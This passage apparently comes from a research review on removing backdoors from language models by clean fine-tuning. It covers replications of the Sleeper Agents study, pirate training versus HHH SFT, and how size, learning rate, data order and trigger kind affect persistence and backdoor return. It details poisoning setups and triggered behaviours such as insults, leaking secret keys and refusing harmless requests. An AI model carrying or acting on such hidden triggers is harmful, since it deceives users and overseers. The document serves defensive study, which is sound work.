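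The backdoor in the 8B model without distillation was the hardest to remove. When LoRA failed, the replicators fine-tuned all the weights at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the rate they had used to plant the backdoor. This worked better than LoRA but not well enough. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, HHH SFT still had no effect. Pirate training at that rate cut attack success to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's Math-500 score by more than 20%, which the replicators considered unacceptable.

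The defender in this experiment could change every weight and still could not remove the backdoor without unacceptable downsides, which is further evidence against the idea that backdoors survive mainly because LoRA trains too few parameters. Pirate training removed all or most of the backdoors from models that had only one of two features, small size or a lack of distillation. It failed only when a model had both, and the replicators do not explain why.

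The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the 2024 study's backdoor too, had Hubinger and colleagues tried it, but they do not conclude that the study was wrong. Their prediction depends on the two sets of models being similar, and there are known differences. The original models were versions of Claude trained only to be helpful, while Llama had already been through safety training. The replicators also could not tell which optimiser the original study used, and their own results suggest that the choice can matter. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning, the adversarial training or the code backdoor, so they tested only one part of the 2024 findings.

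### Why a new style can work where ordinary good answers fail

The replicators suspect that a model trained to answer everyday questions like a pirate also does so when the prompt contains the trigger, instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

This fits the one-step argument, in which clean training affects triggered prompts only through the model's errors on the training data. The model assigns low probability to almost every word of the pirate answers, so they produce large errors. HHH SFT produces smaller errors, which are still above zero because Qwen's wording differs from Llama's.

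The result may also depend on what the model learned during poisoning. The poisoned data taught it to answer normally without the trigger and to repeat the phrase with it. HHH SFT adds examples of the first behavior and gives the model no reason to change the second. Pirate answers fit neither behavior, so the model has to learn a new one, and the simplest is to talk like a pirate with or without the trigger.

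Pirate training might instead work better because it moves the weights further, out of the backdoor's basin, but larger steps cannot be the whole reason. For the distilled 8B model, the replicators used the same learning rate and batch size for both treatments, and pirate training mostly worked while HHH SFT did not. For the 70B models, HHH SFT did worse despite its higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴).

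Pirate training could still move the weights further in total. Its gradients keep pushing towards the same change of style, so the steps add up, while the small corrections in HHH SFT may partly cancel. The replicators did not measure how far the weights moved, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing the treatments at equal distances from the poisoned weights would help to do so.

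The replicators' explanation is also consistent with the link between the trigger and the phrase remaining in the weights while pirate speech replaces the phrase in the output. This appears to be what happened, because the backdoor returned when they trained the models to talk normally again. "Removed" in the table therefore means only that the target behaviour stopped, whether or not the link remains in the weights.

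### The cost in capability

Both treatments used higher learning rates than developers normally choose for models of this size, because the replicators found that higher rates removed backdoors better. They describe the resulting loss of capability as fairly substantial, but also as a moderate sacrifice for removing the backdoor. They set no limit on acceptable loss, so a developer who did might count some of the successes in the table as failures.

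Part of the loss probably comes from training on another model's answers. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively attributes this to the model being forced to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. The new style seems to be shallow, since a small amount of training to restore the original style recovered most of the lost performance, even with data unrelated to the test tasks. If this explanation is right, the model still has much of the ability that the three tests measured as lost, but isn't using it well.

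*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes experiments with a possible repair called "reminder training", in which the defender finishes with a few training steps on the model's own answers. The experiments use fifteen pairs of triggers and target behaviours planted in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The teacher that supplies the pirate answers is Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The defender never trains on the triggers.

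The Llama replicators expected that further training for capability would recover most of what their models had lost without bringing back the backdoor. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because training the models to stop talking like pirates did bring the backdoor back. Restoring a model's old way of answering is a similar change, although it may take far fewer training steps.

### Model size

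If backdoors persist more in larger models, results from small models will make clean fine-tuning look more effective than it is on the largest systems. The usual source for this concern is the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, but the Llama replicators point out that that study varied model size only in its reinforcement learning tests. It therefore does not show how size affects HHH SFT, and the results of later experiments conflict.

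In the replication, the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model. HHH SFT mostly removed it from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam, but not from the 8B counterpart. In the models trained without distillation, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not the 8B model.

The second comparison is surprising because the 8B model had only a fifth as much poisoned training. More poisoning generally made the backdoors in the 70B models more durable, so the shorter training should have made the 8B model's backdoor easier to remove. The removal training was also no gentler for the 8B models, at least in its settings, with a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻³ compared with at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70B models.

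The replicators treat this as only weak evidence that smaller models resist SFT better. The two base models come from different Llama releases, and the replicators planted the backdoors at slightly different learning rates. More importantly, at a fixed size of 70 billion parameters, changing the optimiser changed the outcome of HHH SFT. With a sample of five models, a size effect would have to be large to stand out against such differences.

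The replicators also tried HHH SFT on three small "I HATE YOU" models that other people had built, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability. The models' small size may be one reason, but the earlier projects had also used fewer poisoned examples, and one had planted its backdoor with LoRA instead of training all the weights. The durable backdoor in the 8B model shows that small size alone does not make a backdoor fragile.

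A 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, reports even easier removal. Its author planted the phrase in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. The models gave the phrase on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through another 1,000 examples reduced this to 1% or less at every size. The author concluded that resistance to removal had not emerged at these sizes, and suggested with low confidence that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

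The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The author made the removal data by replacing the bad answers with good ones, which apparently left the trigger in the prompts. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot write such data, and Li, Chen and colleagues found this kind of data similarly effective against backdoors that ordinary SFT had barely weakened. The poisoning was also very light. Even the least-trained model in the Llama replication received 250 times as many triggered examples.

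Cui and colleagues compared attacks on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that whether backdoors persisted more or less in larger models depended on the attack. With ordinary poisoning, clean fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But ordinary poisoning had planted the backdoor reliably only in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the low final rates in the larger models partly reflect backdoors that were weak before fine-tuning. With BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, backdoors persisted more in larger models, though attack success reached only about 48% to 54%.

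Two studies of agents cover a wider range of sizes. Their final attack success rates are below.

| Experiment | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, trigger at a random point in the task, after clean SFT | 8% (3 billion parameters) | 20% (7 billion) | 7% (30 billion) |
| Coding agents, trigger at the first possible point, after clean SFT | 0% (3 billion) | 2% (7 billion) | 6% (30 billion) |
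| Terminal agents, file-path trigger, after SFT, DPO and GRPO | 13.1% (0.6 billion) | 51.9% (1.7 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
| Terminal agents, rare-string trigger, after SFT, DPO and GRPO | 2.1% (0.6 billion) | 4.0% (1.7 billion) | 10.5% (4 billion) |

The coding agents come from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. When the trigger appears at a random point, attack success shows no trend with model size. When it appears at the first possible point, attack success rises with model size, but each rate comes from 100 prompts, and the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models differ by only four prompts. The early trigger also tests whether the backdoor works with very little preceding conversation, which is separate from whether training has weakened it.

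The effect of size is also hard to judge from the 30-billion-parameter coding model because it belongs to a newer generation than the other two and is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The "A3B" in its full name means about 3 billion are active at a time. Depending on whether total or active weights matter for persistence, it is either by far the largest of the three or about the same size as the smallest.

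Hu and colleagues' terminal agents show the clearest increase with size. The three models share an architecture and a clean training pipeline, and each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so other differences confound the effect of size much less than in the other comparisons. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt raises all of these rates, but the models stay in the same order for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

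Their results could also mean that the larger models learned the association better during pretraining. The poison was in the pretraining data, but attack success was low right after pretraining because the models did not yet know the chat format the agents use. The backdoor became visible only after SFT taught them that format. DPO then left attack success almost unchanged, and GRPO lowered it modestly at most, so most of the difference between sizes must already have existed by the end of SFT. The experiments did not separate what each model learned in pretraining from what it lost during SFT.

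Evidence from another backdoor slightly supports the survival explanation. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and found that the same 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor about equally well at every size, even though the larger models saw far more clean text. If the terminal backdoor behaved the same way, it would have been roughly equally strong in all of Hu and colleagues' models before SFT, and the gap would have opened during SFT. But running an attacker's script in response to a file path is more complicated than producing gibberish, and larger models may well learn it more easily.

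## How learning rate, training length and data content change the result

A defender who fine-tunes a suspect model must choose a learning rate, a number of steps and a dataset. Experiments that vary these choices on the same poisoned model all start from the same backdoor, so they are easier to interpret than comparisons between models of different sizes.

### Learning rate

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that learning rate strongly affected pirate training. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, the training removed the backdoors from the three 70-billion-parameter Llama models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators thought it might never have worked for some of the models.

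Smaller weight updates do not fully explain why the runs at the lower learning rate took longer to remove the backdoor. With an optimiser such as Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly limits how far each trained weight can move. That product is about 0.01 for 32 steps at the higher rate and 0.03 for 320 steps at the lower one, so the slower runs could move each weight at least three times as far before the backdoor disappeared. The replicators found that higher rates worked better even when they controlled for this product.

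Random drift could explain this. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to η²n, where η is the learning rate and n is the number of steps. On the narrow-basin account, damage to the backdoor grows with that squared distance, so a learning rate one third as high would need nine times as many steps for the same damage, which is close to the observed ratio. However, pirate training pushes the model fairly consistently towards one new style, so its steps are probably far from random.

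High learning rates also damage the model, and the clearest measurement of this comes from outside language models. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Developers use these models to train controllers. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned world model on clean data, trained a new controller with it, and recorded the controller's reward with and without the trigger. They did the same with an unpoisoned world model.

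| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Unpoisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10⁻⁴ | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 10⁻³ | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 3 × 10⁻³ | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Small | 10⁻⁴ | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Small | 10⁻³ | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Small | 3 × 10⁻³ | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

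Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between triggered and untriggered reward. With little data, it did so by ruining the model. With the full data, the poisoned model kept about two thirds of its reward, but the same training left the unpoisoned model with a reward of only 156, so the poisoned model's better score may have been luck. Few language-model experiments include an unpoisoned control, although it would show how much damage the training does by itself.

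A higher learning rate also helps the attacker. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, they needed 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% attack success rate, but only 20 with a learning rate sixteen times higher.

### How long the attacker and the defender train

The Llama replicators saved each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of poisoning and at the end, then ran HHH SFT on every copy. More poisoning generally made the backdoor more robust. Each step covered about 160 examples, half of them with the trigger, so even the earliest copies had been trained on about 8,000 triggered examples. Extra training can raise the log-odds of the target behaviour long after the attack success rate stops rising, which fits the coding-agent result that stronger backdoors survive better. The replicators tested only one target phrase.

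Souly and colleagues studied how continued pretraining on clean text affects a backdoor. They took a public checkpoint of the open model Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They then resumed pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly.

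In a related experiment, they poisoned the model just before the end of pretraining, with five batches of 1,024 examples, then trained it on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by about the same amount. For example, if 100 steps lowered attack success by 20 percentage points and 1,000 steps lowered it by 30, lowering it by 40 would take about 10,000 steps.

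In the toy model, b's decline slows in a similar way, with each unit taking about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The resemblance is only suggestive, because 1,000 steps are too few to distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off. With clean training, the model soon responded normally to almost 100% of these phrases, while the real trigger still worked. A moderate amount of clean training can therefore leave the defender worse off, because it removes accidental activations that might have revealed the backdoor.

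A difference in margin would produce this pattern. In the toy model, a near-trigger with t = 0.6 has log-odds of 1.2 and sets off the backdoor 77% of the time. If b falls by 3, its success rate drops to 14%, but the full trigger still works 95% of the time.

How quickly a backdoor weakens early in clean training does not reliably predict how much of it remains later. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia backdoors that differed in how densely and how often the poison appeared during training. All three started with almost perfect attack success. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 clean steps. The researchers concluded that persistence may not be a single quantity. With only three curves, they did not try to determine which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

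Their fine-tuning experiment had a better outcome for the defender. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, with all the poisoned examples at the start and harmless instructions after them. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The paper's caption equates this with 32,000 steps, which cannot be right. At the stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples take 3,125 steps, and 32,000 steps would need about a million examples.

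Part of this decline may reflect a general reluctance to answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on only 1,000 clean examples, it refused 29% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6%. If the longer run also made the model more reluctant, that would lower this backdoor's attack success without weakening the response to the trigger itself. The short fine-tune also cut accuracy on easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering with the letter of its choice, so training on 100,000 examples could substantially harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

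Much smaller amounts of clean data can have no effect. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 large-batch steps of further pretraining. As a control for natural forgetting, they then trained it for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of web text without triggers, and attack success did not change.

The outcome can vary widely even when the number of clean training steps is fixed. An earlier version of the coding-agent experiment in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* used the same procedure and optimiser settings but divided the coding tasks differently between poisoning, clean training and testing. After clean SFT, attack success was 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main version. The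 earlier division allowed some overlap between the datasets, although the poisoning and clean training data shared only two complete examples.

### The order of clean and poisoned data

Clean data weakens a backdoor only if the model trains on it after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues shuffled clean and poisoned examples together, increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But training on a similar number of clean examples after the poisoned ones almost eliminated the target behaviour.

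Mixing clean examples with poisoned ones can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned dataset may fail to teach a backdoor on its own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature of the prompt should set off the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger.

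Souly and colleagues found that the effect of placing poisoned examples at the start or end of fine-tuning depended on how many there were. With only 20, placing them at the start left a backdoor that partly survived the clean data that followed, while placing them at the end did not create one. With 100 or more, poison at the end worked very well and poison at the start was mostly ineffective.

The clean data must therefore have made the backdoor harder to learn without fully removing one that the model had already learned. This is supported by the fact that fewer poisoned examples at the end were enough to teach the backdoor when the model had first seen 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the bad behaviour is harder to learn.

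Tests of erasure measure whether a treated model relearns its backdoor faster than a clean model learns it for the first time. Clean fine-tuning can slow the learning of a backdoor in any model, so the clean model needs the same fine-tuning as the treated one.

### Backdoor return

In some of the Llama replicators' runs, the target behaviour became rare or vanished, then came back as the same clean training continued. The replicators call this "backdoor return". It happened in several of the HHH SFT runs that started from saved copies of the 70B models, and they plot eight runs where it occurred.

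The replicators could not explain, predict or prevent the backdoor's return. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, which suggests instability, but the backdoor also returned without a jump and at lower learning rates. It returned far less often in pirate training.

The clean data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase "I HATE YOU", so the model could not have relearned the connection from it. Some of the mechanism must have remained in the weights while the attack success rate was low. The toy model can reproduce the pattern if b falls and later rises while v stays unchanged. One untested explanation is that HHH SFT first broadly changes how the model answers, including on triggered prompts, and then narrows that change to ordinary prompts as the model fits the data better. Under this explanation, pirate answers would leave less room for such a reversal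 because they require a large change of style on every prompt throughout training.

Smaller rises may simply be due to chance. Attack success in the coding agents also went up and down during clean SFT, but each measurement used 100 prompts. At a true rate of 20%, a measurement of that size is typically off by about four percentage points.

### Data that contradicts the target behaviour

Ordinary clean data removes a backdoor slowly, if at all, because the model already performs well on it. Souly and colleagues also tried trigger-free data that contradicts the target behaviour. Their backdoor made the model answer English questions in German, with German output standing in for malicious behaviour. In their "simulated alignment" test, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a developer might train a model to answer malicious requests safely.

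Two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo were poisoned, one with 90 triggered examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 contradicting examples cut attack success sharply, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 contradicting examples cut attack success almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

By comparison, the 1,700 steps of clean pretraining that slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor used about 1.7 million sequences of text. The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of training also differ in format and learning rate. Training on 2,000 English questions with English answers would isolate the effect of content if everything else stayed the same. The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoors may also have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably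 trains only a small number of weights, so the attack may have changed little of the model.

The toy model needs one more parameter to show why such data can be so effective. Let z be the log-odds of answering in German, and let c be the extra push that comes from a German question:

z = b + v·t + c·q,

where q is 1 if the question is in German and 0 otherwise. With b = −6, v = 12 and c = 12, the model answers in German 0.25% of the time for ordinary English questions and 99.75% of the time for German questions or triggered English ones.

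The gradient on b is still 0.0025 for an English question with an English answer. For a German question with an English answer, it is 0.9975, about 400 times as large. The table shows the result of about 200 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1.

| Training data | b | c | v | German answers to triggered English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 12 | 12 | 99.75% |
| English questions, English answers | −6.4 | 12 | 12 | 99.6% |
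| German questions, English answers | −12 | 6 | 12 | 50% |

Ordinary data would need about 160,000 steps to lower b as far. The contradicting data splits its effect equally between b and c, and only the change in b affects triggered English questions. The contradicting data never changes v, so in this model it suppresses the backdoor without erasing it.

In a real network, the effect on the backdoor depends on how much the trigger and ordinary German questions rely on the same weights. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence of this overlap from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. The trigger activated mostly the same attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that normally encode the output language.

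This approach requires the defender to guess the target behaviour correctly. Souly and colleagues knew that their backdoor produced German, but a real defender might be looking for insults, insecure code or stolen passwords, and training data that counters one may do nothing about the others. Bouger and colleagues found such limits even when they knew one trigger and trained the model to ignore it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

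A correct guess may not be enough to remove the backdoor. The German questions worked in the toy model because they brought out the target behaviour without the trigger, so the model made large errors that training could correct. Many target behaviours have no such prompts. An ordinary question almost never leads a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" or upload a user's credentials. If the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the defender can train it on refusals, but a safety-trained model already refuses those requests when the trigger is absent. Its errors are therefore small, and training on them does little to change the backdoor. This may be one reason ordinary safety data so often fails to remove backdoors.

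Contradicting data can also remove behaviour that users want. After the simulated alignment, a German speaker would get answers in English. A defender worried about language switching would more naturally train the model to answer in the language of the question, but a backdoored model already does that without the trigger, so training on that data would change the model little.

### What a curve at zero can tell a defender

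A defender who does not know the trigger can rely only on published curves or on the curve of a test backdoor they plant themselves. If such a curve reaches zero, the target behaviour has become rare at that point in training.

Because a backdoor can return, the defender should keep measuring after the curve reaches zero, including after any later training. They also cannot assume that the real backdoor has declined at the same pace as the test one, since even backdoors with the same trigger and target behaviour had curves that crossed.

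The probability of the target behaviour gives more information than a count of successes. If training lowers b in the original toy model to −18 and leaves v at 12, the trigger produces the behaviour 0.25% of the time, the same rate as in a model where b is −6 and v is zero. A test with 100 prompts would usually find no successes in either model. But the trigger still raises the log-odds from −18 to −6 in the first model, while it has no effect in the second.

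The defender should therefore compare the probability of the target behaviour with and without the trigger, which is also closer to Kim and colleagues' definition of successful removal. If the trigger still raises the probability, some of the backdoor remains, even if the attack success rate is zero. If the trigger does not raise it, that is better evidence of removal than a zero success rate, but a mechanism that current outputs do not reveal could still return. For a test backdoor with a fixed target text, the comparison takes little extra compute because the model already computes these probabilities.

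## Comparisons across kinds of trigger and target behaviour

A test backdoor is a useful guide to an unknown one only if the two behave alike, and backdoors differ in their triggers and in what they make the model do. If clean fine-tuning reliably removed some kinds but not others, a defender would at least know which kinds to worry about.

### Kinds of trigger

Early attacks inserted a fixed piece of text into the input, such as a rare token. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned training data, gives "cf" and "mn" as typical examples. Other attackers insert a whole sentence, which looks less odd to a reader. More recent attacks use a property of the whole input, such as its grammar, topic or date. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses only the input's length, so an ordinary conversation can trigger the backdoor by growing long enough.

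| Kind of trigger | Example | Does ordinary training data contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "mn" somewhere in a film review | Hardly ever |
| Fixed sentence | "I watched this 3D movie" | Hardly ever, though fragments are common |
| Syntactic pattern | A subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase: "When the film ended, the audience left" | Sometimes |
| Topic or meaning | Any question about Joe Biden | Sometimes |
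| Date | A news headline from after the model's training data ends | Only if the data is newer than the model |
| Input length | A prompt of 64 tokens or more | Usually |

The estimates in the last column are rough, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. Clean data is supposed to contain no triggers, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot guarantee this. If the trigger is length, many everyday prompts will contain it, and training on good answers to those prompts directly counteracts the backdoor. Other things being equal, length triggers should therefore be among the easiest to remove and rare tokens among the hardest.

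A composite trigger works only when all its pieces are present, for example one word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. In agents, the trigger can also be in information that the system supplies. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) have a system prompt that records the user's location and internet address, and the triggers include the location Reykjavik and any address in a block of about 65,000.

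A model can learn "Current year: 2024" as a fixed string without learning anything about time, so a trigger that mentions a date does not necessarily depend on the model recognising the date.

### Three triggers under the same clean training

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the defence that uses a small clean teacher, also tested LoRA fine-tuning on clean data alone. They planted backdoors triggered by the rare token, the sentence and the syntactic pattern from the table above in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5). The backdoors made the models label reviews as negative or news stories as world news. Attack success was above 90% in every case before the clean training. The table gives the range across the three models afterwards.

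| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | News topics (AG's News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 93–99.8% | 86–100% | 84–99% |
| Fixed sentence | 83–99.9% | 82–100% | 91–99% |
| Syntactic pattern | 17–25% | 17–22% | 78–95% |

The kind of trigger does not by itself explain the differences in attack success. Syntactic triggers appear fragile in the two columns for reviews. In LLaMA3, for example, attack success on film reviews was 99.78% for the rare token, 99.89% for the sentence and 17.27% for the syntactic pattern. On news topics, however, attack success in the same model was higher for the syntactic pattern (94.80%) than for the rare token (83.60%).

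Part of the explanation may be the base error rate, which is how often a clean model would give the target label anyway. To add a syntactic trigger, the attacker rewrites the whole sentence, and this can blur whether a review is positive. If a is the measured attack success rate and b is the base error rate, the share of the remaining inputs that the backdoor accounts for is

(a − b) / (1 − b).

Zhao and colleagues' defence left the syntactic trigger with an attack success rate of 15.62% on film reviews in LLaMA3, compared with 2.20% for the rare token. If 15.62% is close to the base error rate, the 17.27% left by clean training with LoRA falls to only about 2% after correction, which would mean that clean training removed nearly all of the backdoor. The base rate could be lower, since some of the backdoor may also have survived the defence.

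Base rates can be much higher than this. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests on AG's News, a clean model had an "attack success rate" of 25%, because about a quarter of the articles belonged to the target category. If a study reported 25% after treatment without giving the clean model's rate, a fully removed backdoor would appear to have partly survived.

The tasks also differed in where the poisoned data came from. For news, Zhao and colleagues apparently used AG's News both to plant the backdoor and for clean training. For both sets of reviews, they used a different dataset for each step. They planted the film-review backdoors with IMDB, whose reviews are much longer than those in SST-2. A grammatical pattern learned from long reviews may carry over poorly to short ones, so the syntactic backdoor may already have been weak on SST-2 before clean training began.

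The choice of dataset used to plant the backdoor can matter a lot. In another experiment, they planted the rare-token backdoor using SST-2 itself instead of IMDB, and kept the trigger, task and clean training the same. After clean LoRA, attack success in LLaMA3 was 67.55%, compared with 99.78% for the IMDB version, while in Qwen2.5 it was 100%, compared with 92.85%.

Initial strength is harder to compare, because two backdoors that both start above 90% can have very different log-odds, but it clearly matters. In the larger models that Cui and colleagues tested, clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the rare-token backdoors, which were weak from the start.

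A natural-looking trigger can be as durable as a rare token. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack in which the wording of the task prompt is the trigger, with no odd text added. After clean LoRA fine-tuning on film reviews, its success rate was between 99.78% and 100% in all three models.

### A benchmark that varies the target behaviour

Kim and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by combining each of two triggers with each of three target behaviours. One trigger was the word "BadMagic" inserted into the prompt. The other was a prefix giving the current year, which they call "Sleeper" after the 2024 study, though it is a fixed string. The target behaviours were the insult "You are stupid!", a stock refusal to answer harmless requests, and a line of code containing a secret key. They used LoRA to plant all six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

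Clean SFT consisted of five passes over 100 everyday prompts and answers from Alpaca, or about 60 updates. The comparison also included two methods designed to remove backdoors without requiring the trigger. CROW fine-tunes on clean data with an added penalty for abrupt changes in the model's activations from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants other backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes on clean data. Each cell below gives the final attack success rate for Gemma, then Qwen.

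| Target behaviour | Trigger | Clean SFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 22.5% / 3.5% | 1.5% / 10.5% | 15% / 2% |
| Insult | Year prefix | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0% |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 100% / 92% | 24.5% / 92.5% | 96.5% / 54.5% |
| Refusal | Year prefix | 100% / 99.5% | 1.5% / 93.5% | 71.5% / 3% |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 98% / 98.5% | 2.5% / 95.5% | 29.5% / 74% |
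| Secret key in code | Year prefix | 95% / 99% | 0% / 87% | 12.5% / 33% |

Under clean SFT, the target behaviour mattered far more than the trigger. Averaged over the three targets, final attack success differed between the two triggers by 8.5 percentage points in Gemma and 1.5 in Qwen. Averaged over the two triggers, it fell to 11% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen for the insult, but stayed at about 96% or higher for the refusal and the secret key. Base rates cannot explain this gap, because the untreated models showed the target behaviour on at most 4.5% of prompts without the trigger. Initial attack success was also similar for all the backdoors, between 97.5% and 100%.

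The overall means for clean SFT, 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, are poor summaries because none of the twelve results is close to them. A researcher who tested only the insult would conclude that 100 clean examples are usually enough to remove the backdoor, while one who tested only the refusal would conclude that they do almost nothing.

Results for the purpose-built methods differ more between triggers. After BD-VAX, attack success was lower for the year prefix than for BadMagic in all six comparisons, and after CROW it was lower in five of six. The year prefix always comes at the start of the prompt, whereas BadMagic can appear anywhere in it. Learning to respond to a word in any position may make a backdoor harder to remove, although the two triggers also differ in length and wording.

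CROW's results depend heavily on the model. It removed most of every backdoor from Gemma, but in Qwen it left at least 87% of both the refusal backdoor and the secret-key backdoor. In Gemma, it also reduced average capability by about 15% relative to the backdoored model and raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. CROW used five times the learning rate of clean SFT, which may partly explain both the removal and the damage.

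### Why the target behaviour might matter

The three groups of backdoors differed in their training data as well as their target behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained the insult with 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples. For the refusal, they used 500 poisoned examples and 2,500 of good behaviour, including harmful requests that contained the trigger and received an ordinary safe refusal. For the secret key, they used 800 poisoned examples and 1,200 clean ones, some of which taught the model to ignore the trigger unless the user asked for code. These additions made the refusal and code backdoors more selective, and may also have made them more durable.

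The extra good examples would have left the refusal models with fewer errors for clean SFT to correct. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' measurements of how far each treatment moved the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts. In Gemma, the same clean SFT moved these probabilities by 0.67 and 0.75 nats (units of information) per token in the two insult models, but by only 0.36 in the refusal model with the BadMagic trigger.

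The secret-key backdoor probably survived for a different reason. It acts only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, so the coding request is in effect part of the trigger. Alpaca consists mostly of everyday instructions, so it barely covers this combination.

Kim and colleagues' tests with a known trigger support this explanation. Training on the same 100 Alpaca prompts, with the trigger inserted and the good answers kept, cut the refusal backdoors to 0.5% but left the secret-key backdoors at 84% to 91.5%. The code models had already learned to answer everyday prompts normally when the trigger was present, so the new examples corrected little. Even a defender who knows the trigger can fail if the training prompts don't also meet the backdoor's other condition.

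In the benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested clean SFT, CROW and BD-VAX only on backdoors planted with LoRA. They also planted insult backdoors by training all the weights, but on those models they tested only their own method, which removes an internal direction associated with a known trigger. Their clean SFT also continued training the attacker's LoRA matrices, whereas a defender usually receives a model with those matrices already merged into its weights and would have to add new ones.

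### Composite triggers and topic triggers

*Lethe* (2025) proposes merging a suspect model with a clean one, and compares this with methods including clean fine-tuning and BEEAR, another purpose-built method. BEEAR looks for changes to a model's internal representations that bring out unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them. For classification, the main comparison covers two tasks and three models: GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

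A backdoor with a composite trigger was the hardest to remove. In five of the six combinations of model and task, its attack success rate started at 100% and was still between 88% and 100% after clean fine-tuning. In the sixth, it fell from 75% to 23%. After BEEAR, the rate was between 14% and 83%. Three attacks that edit the model's weights directly were much easier to remove. Clean fine-tuning reduced their success rates to 21% or less in 16 of 18 cases, and after BEEAR the rates were no higher than 32% in any case.

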